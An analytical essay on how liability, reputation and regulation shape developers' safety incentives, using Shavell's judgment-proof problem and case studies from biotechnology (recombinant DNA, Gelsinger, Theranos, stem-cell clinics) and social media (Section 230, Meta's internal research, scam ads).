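Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if they cannot pay in full for the harm they do. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a person with $30,000 treats an accident that would bring $100,000 of liability exactly like one that would bring $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Shavell notes that liability for a drug with bad side effects or a batch of spoiled food could use up the assets of even a large enterprise.

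Shavell argues that a judgment-proof company may take too little care, and may also take up an activity it should avoid. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions of dollars, but the utility can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build the plant when another kind of power station would be better for society, and then spend too little on safety.

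The type of liability also matters. The formula above describes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell shows that a negligence rule works better than strict liability on companies with limited assets, and the gas store can illustrate why.

Without the wall, a company with $2 billion in assets faces an expected liability of $48 million (2.4 per cent of $2 billion). Under strict liability, the wall reduces this to $32 million, and the $16 million saving is too small for the company to build it. Under a negligence rule that requires the wall, building it removes the whole $48 million, so the company builds it. In this example, a company needs assets of about $1.7 billion for the wall to be worthwhile under negligence, and $5 billion under strict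 liability.

However, the negligence rule has this advantage only if a court can determine what a careful company would have done. Engineers have stored gas for a long time, so a judge can consult their standards. A new technology may have no settled standard, and the company may be the only one that knows which precautions were available. The negligence rule, which works best when companies have limited assets, is therefore hardest to apply to the new products that permissive doctrines mostly concern.

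Shavell goes through several remedies and finds a drawback in each:

- A safety rule can require the wall, but it does not charge the company for the risk that remains, so the company may still open too many stores.
- A minimum level of assets keeps out companies that could do the job well. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A small company might be able to pay that much for the risk without having millions in the bank.
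- Courts can extend liability to a parent company or someone else with money and control over the risk, which helps only if there is such a party.
- The threat of prison can move people who have little to lose financially, but criminal punishment is costly for society.

Compulsory insurance is another option, but it makes a company more careful only when insurers can see how careful the company is, as Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

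A company that cannot pay damages poses a different problem from one that might avoid liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize earlier writers for treating the two as the same. The difference affects what a court can do. If the gas company has a 40 per cent chance of having to pay, a court could restore its incentive by multiplying damages by two and a half, so that it expects to pay $80 million more without the wall than with it. But this works only if the company has $25 billion. If it has only $2 billion, larger damages would not change its incentive.

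### When reputation works

Customers can punish a company much faster than a court can, and they don't have to prove anything. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives several examples. In 1982, seven people died after taking contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and its market share fell from 35 to 5 per cent. It recovered to 24 per cent after the maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons. In 1996, sales of Odwalla's natural juices fell by 90 per cent after bacteria in the juice killed one person and made sixty others ill.

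Manufacturers can also profit from a reputation for safety. Volvo has been able to charge extra for its cars, apparently because they do well in crash tests and have safety features that other cars lack. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a chainsaw. If a $25 guard prevents $100 of expected injuries, a buyer who knows this will gladly pay $25 more for a saw that has one. The manufacturer will then fit the guard to make the sale, even without the threat of a lawsuit.

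But buyers have to know about the guard and what it does, and they can underestimate or overestimate a product's safety. Audi's American sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 23,000 in 1988 after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, though a US study attributed the acceleration to driver error. Many people also pay far more for bottled water than for tap water because they think it is purer. A company concerned about its reputation will try to make its products look safe, which requires making them safe only if buyers can tell the difference.

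Polinsky and Shavell list the harms that buyers are likely to miss: those that are small or rare, hard to connect to the product, slow to appear, or sometimes concealed by the company. The seizures from the sleep headband would be easy to miss. Small sellers also get less scrutiny. Journalists and regulators watch popular cars and medicines closely, but they may never notice a fault in space heaters from a small local manufacturer.

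Concern for reputation protects people who are not customers even less. A pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas make people ill, but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. Similarly, most of the gas company's customers live far from the store and buy its gas because it is cheap. Polinsky and Shavell point out that Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to $23.6 billion in the next, though this is weak evidence because revenue also depends on the price of oil.

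If customers did care, they could make up for some weakness in the courts. For the company with ample assets and a 40 per cent chance of having to pay, the wall saves $32 million in expected damages, $8 million less than the wall costs. The wall would become worthwhile if a leak would also cost the company more than $1 billion in lost profits. The threat of losing customers adds less incentive for a company that the leak would bankrupt anyway. If the $2 billion it owns already includes the value of its future business, its owners have nothing further to lose when the customers leave.

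Polinsky and Shavell think manufacturers' concern for their reputation weakens the case for product liability, meaning a manufacturer's liability to its own customers. They argue that liability adds little safety for widely sold products, and that for every dollar victims receive, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Researchers had studied only a few such products and found no measurable gain in safety from liability. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky 2010) defends this branch of law, which American courts greatly expanded in the 1960s and 1970s.

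Polinsky and Shavell's argument, which a permissive author might cite as evidence that markets can manage without lawsuits, does not show that customers alone would keep a new and unregulated product safe. It relies on safety regulation as well as reputation, and its leading examples, cars and medicines, are among the most regulated products. Polinsky and Shavell also say that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers.

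### Five conditions

The incentive assumption holds reasonably well when five conditions are met:

1. Outsiders can learn of the risk. Someone buying a used car can see a bald tyre but not a cracked brake line.
2. Outsiders can trace the harm to the developer. After a buffet with twelve dishes from twelve neighbours, nobody knows whose cooking made the guests ill.
3. The law makes the developer pay. A gym may owe nothing for a snapped cable if its members signed a waiver.
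4. The developer can pay, and soon enough to matter. A roofer who has closed the business by the time the roof leaks will not pay for the repair.
5. People can stop the harm and repair it. A shop can take back a faulty kettle, but nobody can take back rabbits that a farmer let loose ten years ago.

Most of these come from the formula. The chance of having to pay, q, is the chance that someone discovers the harm, times the chance that they can trace it to the company, times the chance that the law then holds the company responsible. If people discover half of all harms, can trace half of those, and win damages in 80 per cent of the traced cases, q is 0.2. The gas company's wall would then save it $16 million, the same as if the company had only $2 billion. A is the company's ability to pay, and k is the speed of payment.

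Reputation works under slightly different conditions. Customers can leave without a law to help them, and they sometimes leave on suspicion. But they need to know about the danger, have somewhere else to go, and either be at risk themselves or care about those who are. Where a developer mostly harms strangers, its incentive to make the product safe depends almost entirely on the conditions about law and payment.

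The formula takes the size of the harm as given, so it leaves out the need to stop and repair the harm. In practice, the size of the harm often depends on how quickly someone reacts. If a leak does $1 billion of damage a week, a company with $2 billion has nothing more to lose after two weeks, so it no longer has a financial reason to hurry even though the harm is still growing. And if nobody can repair the harm, a company may pay all the damages a court orders and still leave the victims no better off.

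None of the conditions has to hold perfectly. A cheap precaution may be profitable even if q is low, and a company may fit a $25 guard because a few well-informed buyers ask for it. The more a precaution costs relative to the harm it prevents, the more fully the conditions have to hold.

### Companies that care

Suppose the gas company's owners care about the neighbours as well as money. If the company has $2 billion in assets, building the wall saves the owners $16 million, and the other $64 million of its benefit goes to people outside the company. The owners will build it if they value a dollar of harm to those people at more than about 38 cents of their own money. If the only problem is that the company has just a 40 per cent chance of having to pay, or would pay ten years later, less than 20 cents is enough.

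Good motives can therefore make a difference even if a developer does not put safety first. Fairly modest concern for others can make up for weak incentives, although more is needed as the incentives get weaker. With all three problems at once, the owners would have to value a dollar of their neighbours' money at about 48 cents of their own. A permissive author could reasonably rely partly on the benevolence assumption and partly on the incentive assumption.

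But the caring company pays for its concern. After counting what the wall saves it, the company with $2 billion is still $24 million worse off than if it had not built. Suppose it sells four million canisters of gas over the life of the store and has a rival of the same size that skips the wall. To recover the full $40 million, the caring company must charge $10 more per canister. Customers who cannot see the wall, or who live far away, will buy from the rival. More of the gas then ends up behind a single wall, so one company's good intentions may do little for the city as a whole. (Models of AI races describe a similar pressure.)

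Investors can also penalise the company by moving their money to the rival, replacing the managers, or buying the company and cancelling the wall. A founder who controls the votes and makes a comfortable profit can resist them for years. A founder who has to raise money every few months is less able to resist, because each new investor can ask why the company is spending $40 million on something its competitors do without.

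How far a company that cares about safety can act on it depends largely on what its customers can see. Volvo could charge more for safety because buyers could judge it from crash tests. If no one outside the company can check a precaution, a company with few competitors can still afford to take it, but one with many may go out of business if it does. This is a problem for the permissive doctrines because buyers also need competitors to turn to when a company's product proves dangerous.

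## What happened in biotechnology?

Regulators have treated different parts of biotechnology differently. An American company needs federal approval before it can sell a new drug, but for decades a laboratory could invent a blood test and sell it without any federal review of the test. Scientists largely wrote the first rules for gene splicing. Many developers behaved well, especially while there was little money to be made. In the worst cases, developers had a financial interest and knew of problems that outsiders could not see. One of those cases happened under some of the strictest rules in medical research.

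### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. When she described the plan at a summer course, her teacher, Robert Pollack, was alarmed that the altered bacteria might make people ill, and she never carried out the experiment. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the controversy over recombinant DNA (DNA that joins pieces from different organisms) to this episode.

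In July 1974 Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, and several colleagues published an open letter asking scientists to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new kinds of drug resistance, and the other would link genes from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued similar guidelines in 1976.

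The pause is the best evidence in this history for the assumption that developers put safety first. Scientists competing for discoveries delayed their work to protect laboratory workers and the public from a danger that nobody had yet observed. But the pause lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments, and few of the scientists yet stood to make money.

Stanford already stood to make money from the basic technique, though most of the scientists at the meeting did not know it. In November 1974, three months before they met, the university had applied for a patent in the names of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the talks on safety. Cohen refused to discuss it when a colleague asked him about it at Asilomar. He maintained that he would not gain personally, and later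 argued that Stanford could use the patent to make companies follow the NIH guidelines. This would have filled a gap, since the guidelines did not bind privately funded research.

Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, and several laboratories were soon racing to clone the gene for insulin. Early in 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the guidelines by using a carrier for the gene that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi describes this as a young researcher's mistake, but after the scientists discovered the breach on 4 February, they kept working with the cloned genes and destroyed them only later. The story came out through rumours and a reporter's questions. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

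The guidelines required a maximum-security laboratory for cloning natural human DNA. Genentech legally avoided this requirement when Boyer hired chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which also avoided the hazard the guidelines were meant to control. By September 1978 the company's bacteria were making insulin. The safety rule and the profit motive worked well together here because the rule made the safer method the faster one.

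The epidemic that some scientists had feared never came, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978. An author who favors permissive innovation can fairly say that the scientists took precautions against a danger that turned out to be small. The precautions were also a fairly light burden, and did not stop Genentech from producing insulin a little over four years after Berg's letter.

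### Genetically modified crops

Crops are a better case for the permissive side. In 1986 the White House published the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*, which left genetically modified products to existing laws and agencies. The Department of Agriculture dealt with plant pests, the Environmental Protection Agency with crops that make their own pesticide, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with food. Companies still needed the government's agreement for field trials and for pesticidal crops. But from 1992 the FDA relied mainly on companies to consult it voluntarily about food safety before they sold anything.

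Thirty years after the framework, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 publications for *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). The committee found no substantiated evidence that the crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventionally bred ones. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten these crops since the mid-1990s, with trends in western Europe, where they mostly had not, and saw no difference it could attribute to the crops. The committee acknowledged that such a comparison could miss a small or slow effect. It did find a serious agricultural problem in the weeds and insects that had evolved resistance where farmers relied too heavily on one herbicide or toxin. But More chose these crops as one of his main examples of excessive precaution, and the evidence on food safety supports him.

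Companies also had good reason to be careful, because outsiders could detect their mistakes, which could then cost them money. In 2000 campaigners found traces of StarLink maize in taco shells. The EPA had approved StarLink only for animals because of doubts about allergies. Anyone with the right laboratory test could detect it, and it could be traced to one large company, Aventis. Food manufacturers recalled their products, and Aventis withdrew the maize and compensated farmers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested blood from 28 people who had reported reactions and found no sign that the maize had caused them. Aventis had failed to keep StarLink out of human food, but outsiders discovered this within about two years.

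### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Between 1997 and 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) tested a gene therapy for a rare liver disorder that often kills babies, to find a safe dose. They used a modified virus to carry a working gene into the liver. Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, had a mild form of the disorder and did not expect to benefit. He received the highest dose on 13 September 1999 and died four days later from a massive immune reaction to the virus.

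The necessary rules were already in place. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* recounts that an NIH advisory committee, the FDA and the ethics boards of two hospitals had all approved the trial. But when some earlier volunteers had liver reactions severe enough that the researchers' own protocol required a pause, the researchers continued the trial and did not immediately tell the FDA. They were also slow to report that monkeys had died after higher doses, and did not tell volunteers about those deaths. On the day of the infusion, Gelsinger's liver was working too poorly for him to qualify for the trial.

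The researchers may not have expected anyone to die. The monkeys that died had received about 15 times Gelsinger's dose, and monkeys given his dose had only minor liver damage. Penn has always maintained that nobody could have foreseen Gelsinger's death. But a stopping rule is meant to protect volunteers when researchers do not know what will happen next.

James Wilson, who directed Penn's gene therapy institute and sponsored the trial, had helped found Genovo, a company that held the rights to market his discoveries. He and his family owned 30 per cent of it, Penn owned 3.2 per cent, and Genovo gave the institute more than $4 million a year. In 1995 a Penn committee examined this arrangement closely and let Wilson keep his shares, but took away their voting rights and barred him from the company's scientific board. The draft minutes of one meeting include a question, missing from the final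 minutes, about how Wilson and Penn could avoid paying damages if a patient died.

Wilson denied that money had affected any clinical decision. Jesse's father wrote in *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent* that the men involved "were not bad men doing evil" but were "blinded by ambition and greed". If he is right, developers who care about the people they treat can still misread a warning because they badly want the product to work. The benevolence assumption therefore depends on developers' judgement as well as their intentions.

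The *Washington Post* reported Gelsinger's death 12 days after it happened, and the FDA shut down the institute's human trials in January 2000. The NIH and FDA then reminded gene therapy researchers everywhere of their duty to report serious side effects, and the NIH soon received nearly 700 reports, some of them about earlier deaths. At another medical centre, researchers had suspended a trial in June 1999 after three of the first six patients, all terminally ill with cancer, had died, and the NIH had not known. Neglect was this widespread because researchers had learned that nobody would check, not because one man held shares.

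Gelsinger's family sued in September 2000 and settled within weeks for an undisclosed sum. The federal government did not settle its case until February 2005. Penn Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005) reproduces the Justice Department's announcement, which alleged false statements going back to July 1998. Penn paid $517,496, about an eighth of what Genovo had been giving the institute each year, and a participating children's hospital paid a similar amount. Neither the institutions nor the researchers admitted wrongdoing. Wilson accepted five years of restrictions on research with human volunteers. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, he was due to receive stock then worth about $13.5 million, although its price later collapsed.

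### Theranos and laboratory tests

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised to run a full range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. In autumn 2013 the company began selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies. *United States v. Elizabeth Holmes and Ramesh Balwani* (Godfrey and Papagiannopoulos, 2023) explains the gap in the rules that made this possible. The FDA believed it had the power to review tests that a laboratory designed and used itself, but had chosen not to review most of them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) certified and inspected laboratories, but did not review their tests before they went on sale.

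Prosecutors alleged that Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, knew the technology was unreliable for several tests, including those for HIV and calcium. Some laboratory staff also knew. Outsiders found out in October 2015, about two years after the launch, when the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation that drew on former employees. CMS inspectors then found that nearly a third of the quality checks on Theranos's own technology fell outside the company's acceptable range, according to Public Citizen's *Secrets of the Youngest Female Health Care Ex-Billionaire*. In January 2016 CMS warned of "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety".

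By then one woman had received a false result suggesting that she had HIV. Another, who had already had three miscarriages, received a result suggesting a fourth, but later gave birth to a healthy baby. More patients could have been harmed if Theranos had not secretly run the vast majority of samples on ordinary machines from other manufacturers. It eventually voided every result from its own devices, but did not tell all the patients affected. The Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld the trial judge's finding that the company had not voided the results voluntarily.

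A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, while a separate jury convicted Balwani of both. She was sentenced to more than 11 years and he to almost 13, and the judge declined to lengthen either sentence for harm to patients. Holmes has reportedly been approved to move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*). The two must also pay $452 million to 14 victims (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Elizabeth Holmes’ Fraud Conviction Upheld by Ninth Circuit*). Their company, Theranos, no longer exists. The courts punished the lies to investors much more heavily than the risk to patients. A company that was equally careless with blood tests but honest with its investors would have faced much less legal risk.

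Thierer could correctly reply that fraud is illegal under any doctrine, and that reporters and inspectors brought Theranos down without a licensing system. But the fraud lasted because nobody had the job of asking for evidence that the tests worked before patients relied on them. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and advocacy group, argued in 2021 that this gap had given Theranos a reason to sell its tests as a laboratory service, though it accepted that most laboratories were nothing like Theranos.

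In May 2024 the FDA tried to close the gap with a rule, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests*, under which it would have gradually begun treating these tests like other medical devices. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, and the FDA restored the old wording that September (Gonzalez, *Ten Words We Won't Miss*, 2025). The court held that the FDA had exceeded its authority, and the agency did not appeal, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). AABB, an association for blood banks and transfusion services, had opposed the rule because it might burden laboratories and stifle innovation.

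Congress has not settled the matter. A bill that Representative Neal Dunn introduced in May 2026 would declare that laboratory tests are not medical devices and make CMS mainly responsible for them. Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) calls this a transfer of authority rather than deregulation, because the bill would keep and sometimes extend requirements on validity and monitoring after launch. CMS also asked for comments on its laboratory rules by 14 September 2026. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) replied that laboratories should meet the existing standards and keep their freedom to develop new tests quickly. Sundling (2026), in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, warned that CMS was expected to propose looser rules. For now, the FDA has authority over test kits, components and some software, but laboratories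 can generally offer their own tests without submitting them to the agency first.

### Stem-cell clinics

Hundreds of American clinics sell injections of cells, often taken from a patient's own fat, for conditions from sore knees to blindness. *Selling Stem Cells in the USA* (Turner and Knoepfler, 2016) counted 351 such businesses with 570 clinics. Under rules from the early 2000s, the FDA treats these cells as a drug if a clinic processes them more than minimally or uses them for a new purpose in the body. Many clinics argued that they were only performing surgery, and for years the FDA rarely challenged them.

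In 2015 a Florida clinic injected cells into both eyes of three elderly women with a common form of sight loss, and all three lost most of their remaining vision. Each had paid $5,000. A cautious researcher would have treated one eye first. Other doctors saw the women afterward, but the wider medical profession learned of the danger almost two years later, when Kuriyan and colleagues described the cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2017. The FDA sued the clinic's owners in 2018 and won a court order against them in June 2019. Meanwhile the agency had given most other clinics three years to comply with the existing rules, and it later extended the deadline to May 2021.

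The sudden blindness was easy to connect to the injections, but a patient whose sore knee doesn't improve after an injection may blame the condition of the knee rather than the treatment. A clinic that can already charge thousands of dollars for an unproven treatment also has little reason to pay for a trial that might show it doesn't work.

The FDA's legal position has since improved. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit reversed a lower court and held that a California company's fat-cell treatments were drugs. But in July 2025 a Florida law took effect that lets doctors offer some unapproved stem-cell treatments for orthopaedic problems, wounds and pain. A state cannot override federal drug law, so a Florida clinic in 2026 may follow state law and still break federal law. What happens to the clinic will depend on whether the FDA acts.

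### Trials paid for by the manufacturer

Larouche and Yu point out that even in drug approval, the strictest part of the field, the company seeking approval carries out the trials. Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues examined how much the funder matters in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane systematic review. They pooled the results of 75 papers comparing drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with those that had other funding.

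Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. There were too few data on side effects to tell whether sponsored studies differed.

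Sponsored studies were no worse than others by the usual measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and were slightly better on blinding. The bias may therefore come from choices that those measures miss, such as comparing a drug with a weak rival or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Companies may also fund trials mainly of products that they already expect to succeed, which would explain part of the gap without any bias. Whatever the cause, knowing who paid for a study helps predict its result.

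### The cost of caution

Strict rules can also do harm. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Using earlier sales, he estimated that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all drug purchases.

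Peltzman could not be sure that the law had caused the whole decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not passed such a strict law. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that something else, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, caused much of the decline, though the law still appears responsible for a substantial part.

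The benefits are also open to dispute. Peltzman thought that patients had wasted little on useless drugs before 1962. But when the FDA went back over products approved between 1938 and 1962, it had found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective by 1984. Doctors had been prescribing some of them for decades, so the market had been slow to weed them out. (Thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects and gave Congress the push to act, is not evidence for the efficacy rule. An FDA reviewer had already kept it off the American market under the older safety law.)

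The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* (2017) argues that approval also lets companies with approved drugs charge more, because it keeps out competitors as well as dangerous products. Some patients pay those higher prices or die waiting for a drug, but unlike the women in Florida, they can't be named or photographed for a newspaper.

Thierer's favourite example of precaution in biotechnology is 23andMe, which sells genetic tests that customers take at home. In November 2013 the FDA ordered the company to stop selling health reports that the agency had never authorised. The FDA feared, for instance, that a false result for a breast cancer gene could lead a woman to have needless surgery, but it did not point to any customer who had done so. Green and Farahany argued in *Nature* in 2014 that the FDA was overcautious, because studies suggested that few people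 took drastic steps after seeing such results.

The order held the company back but did not close it. The FDA authorised a first health report in February 2015, reports on the risk of ten diseases in 2017, and one on three breast cancer variants in 2018. When 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it had more pressing problems than the FDA's restrictions. Most customers needed only one test in their lives, and in 2023 hackers had obtained information on about 6.9 million of them. The FDA had been concerned with accuracy and medical advice, so the theft supports Thierer's argument that a rule written in advance may guard against the wrong danger.

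The FDA stopped 23andMe, whose machines read DNA fairly reliably, in the same autumn that Theranos began selling unreliable blood tests in pharmacies. The 23andMe home kit counted as a medical device that needed authorisation, while Theranos could present its tests as a laboratory service.

### Which of the five conditions held

| Case | Outsiders could learn of the risk | Harm was traceable | The law made the developer pay | Payment was possible and prompt | Harm could be stopped and repaired |
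|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Yes, because scientists published their fears | Doubtful | Untested | Not for an epidemic | Doubtful |
| Modified crops (StarLink) | Yes, with a laboratory test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, by recall |
| Gelsinger's trial | Only after he died | Yes | Yes, by settlement | Family in about a year, government in five | Stopped, but not repaired |
| Theranos | Only after staff spoke out | Partly | Mainly for investors | Slow, and the company dissolved | Stopped after about two years |
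| Stem-cell clinics | Rarely | Only for obvious injuries | Seldom before 2019 | Uncertain for small clinics | Not for lost sight |

Whether outsiders could find out about the problem made the most difference. With StarLink, campaigners could buy a box of taco shells and test it, and the other conditions then took effect. In the Gelsinger and Theranos cases, the people running the trial or the laboratory saw the warning signs first and withheld them from those who could have acted. Stricter approval would probably have caught Theranos, but strict approval did not save Gelsinger, because the four bodies that had approved his trial depended on the researchers to report what happened afterwards.

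The scientists who paused their work in 1974 are the exception. Hardly any of the conditions held for them, so liability and reputation cannot explain much of their caution, and the benevolence assumption explains it better. But they were mostly academics with nothing yet to sell. Less than three years later, when laboratories were racing to clone insulin, researchers at the San Francisco laboratory learned that they were breaking the rules and kept going.

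## What happened in social media?

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube all opened without a licence or a safety test. For most of their history, American law shielded them from many of the lawsuits that permissive doctrines rely on to deal with harm afterwards. Social media is therefore closer to a purely permissive regime than any part of biotechnology. By 2019, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Juries first held social media companies liable for harm to young users in March 2026.

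### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, after two lawsuits about online forums. In 1991 a federal court compared CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its forums, to a library or a newsstand, and held that it was not liable for a libel it knew nothing about. In 1995 a New York court held that CompuServe's rival Prodigy could be liable because it tried to remove offensive posts, so the safest policy for a company after the two rulings was to remove nothing.

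Section 230 reversed that result. A court may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information someone else provides, and a second clause protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. These protections do not cover federal crimes, copyright claims or anything the company writes itself. Since 2018 they have also excluded some claims over sex trafficking.

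Courts read the law broadly. In 1995 an anonymous prankster on America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL, but new posts kept appearing. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that AOL was not liable, despite his complaints. In 2019 another appeals court rejected Matthew Herrick's case against the dating app Grindr. Herrick's former boyfriend had used fake profiles on the app to send more than a thousand men to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app was badly designed because it lacked features to stop impersonators, but the court decided that his complaint was really about what another user had posted.

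As a result, a platform was unlikely to have to pay for harm that came through a user's post, even if outsiders could easily discover and trace it. Because a precaution against such harm saved almost nothing in damages, a company had reason to take it only if it helped keep users or advertisers, or if somebody at the company cared about preventing the harm.

Defenders credit Section 230 with much of the open internet. A review site can publish a customer's complaint about a builder without first finding out whether it is true, and Wikipedia can let strangers edit its articles. A small forum can get a lawsuit dismissed before legal fees force it to close. Every service can remove spam and abuse without taking on Prodigy's liability. Thierer claims that many intermediaries would not have survived without this protection, and Craigslist's response to the 2018 sex-trafficking exception gives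 that claim some support. Days after Congress passed the exception, Craigslist closed its entire personals section, including ordinary dating ads, because it did not want to risk the rest of the site.

These benefits are a weaker reason to protect a company's own decisions about what to show people and how to keep them watching. But in 2019 a federal appeals court held that the shield also covered Facebook's software for recommending posts and contacts.

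### Meta's research on teenagers

Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook (as Meta was then called) in 2021, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The *Journal* began publishing stories about them that September. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to another, from 2020, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

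Facebook replied that the one in three were girls who already had body image issues, and that some of the research involved only about 40 teenagers. It also pointed to a survey covering 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety. On 11 of them, teenage girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that it was "just not true" that the company put profit ahead of safety. He asked why it would have created a research programme if it wanted to ignore the results.

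Zuckerberg has a point. A company with no interest in safety would hardly have paid for these surveys, and teenagers' own accounts of what made them feel worse cannot establish the cause. But the company kept the findings to itself, and even after two years of internal research it was planning a version of Instagram for children under 13. It paused that plan 13 days after the *Journal* published its story on teenage girls, apparently because of the publicity.

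Meta had some experimental evidence too. Court filings made public in November 2025 describe a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen had people stop using Facebook. After a week, they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. The plaintiffs say Meta buried the evidence, while Meta says the study's method was flawed. The participants did know they had given up Facebook, so some may have felt better because they expected to.

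### Studies from outside the company

Facebook's early history is a better test, because the site reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compares when Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with the results of a national survey of student health.

Suppose the average depression score rises by three points at a college that has just got Facebook, and by one point over the same months at a college that doesn't have it yet. The one-point rise presumably reflects something that affected students everywhere, such as the economy, so the estimated effect of Facebook is the other two points. The method works if the two colleges would have changed in the same way without Facebook, which is more plausible than assuming that heavy and light users are alike.

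Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to leave the median student worse off than about 53 per cent of students. They estimate that this is roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. More students also said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The economists attribute the effect mainly to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

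The students were mostly adults, though, and the website they used had no phone app or endless stream of recommended videos. The effect on a 13-year-old who uses Instagram today could be larger or smaller.

In December 2023 a National Academies committee reviewed the research on adolescents and was much more cautious. It said that the literature did not support the conclusion that social media "causes changes in adolescent health at the population level". Many of the studies measured use and mood at the same time, so they could not tell whether heavy use made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers used their phones more. The committee also found benefits, such as support for isolated teenagers. But it did not conclude that the platforms were safe, and it recommended design standards and asked companies to give researchers better access to their data.

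Even a well-established average effect would be hard to use in court. Suppose a platform raises the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 in every 100. Without the platform, two of the 27 would not have depression, but nobody can tell which two. Each of the 27 has about a 7 per cent chance of being one of them, far below the more-likely-than-not standard that civil courts generally apply. If all 27 sued with only this statistic as evidence, they would all lose, and the platform would pay nothing for the two cases it caused.

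### Revenue from scam advertisements

Scam advertisements are simpler evidence of Meta's incentives, because nobody disputes that they do harm. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described a cache of Meta's internal documents, in an article reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Late in 2024 Meta projected that it would earn about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam ads a day. Meta banned an advertiser only when its software calculated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud, and charged other suspected scammers higher prices. Higher prices may discourage scammers, but they also earn Meta more from those who stay.

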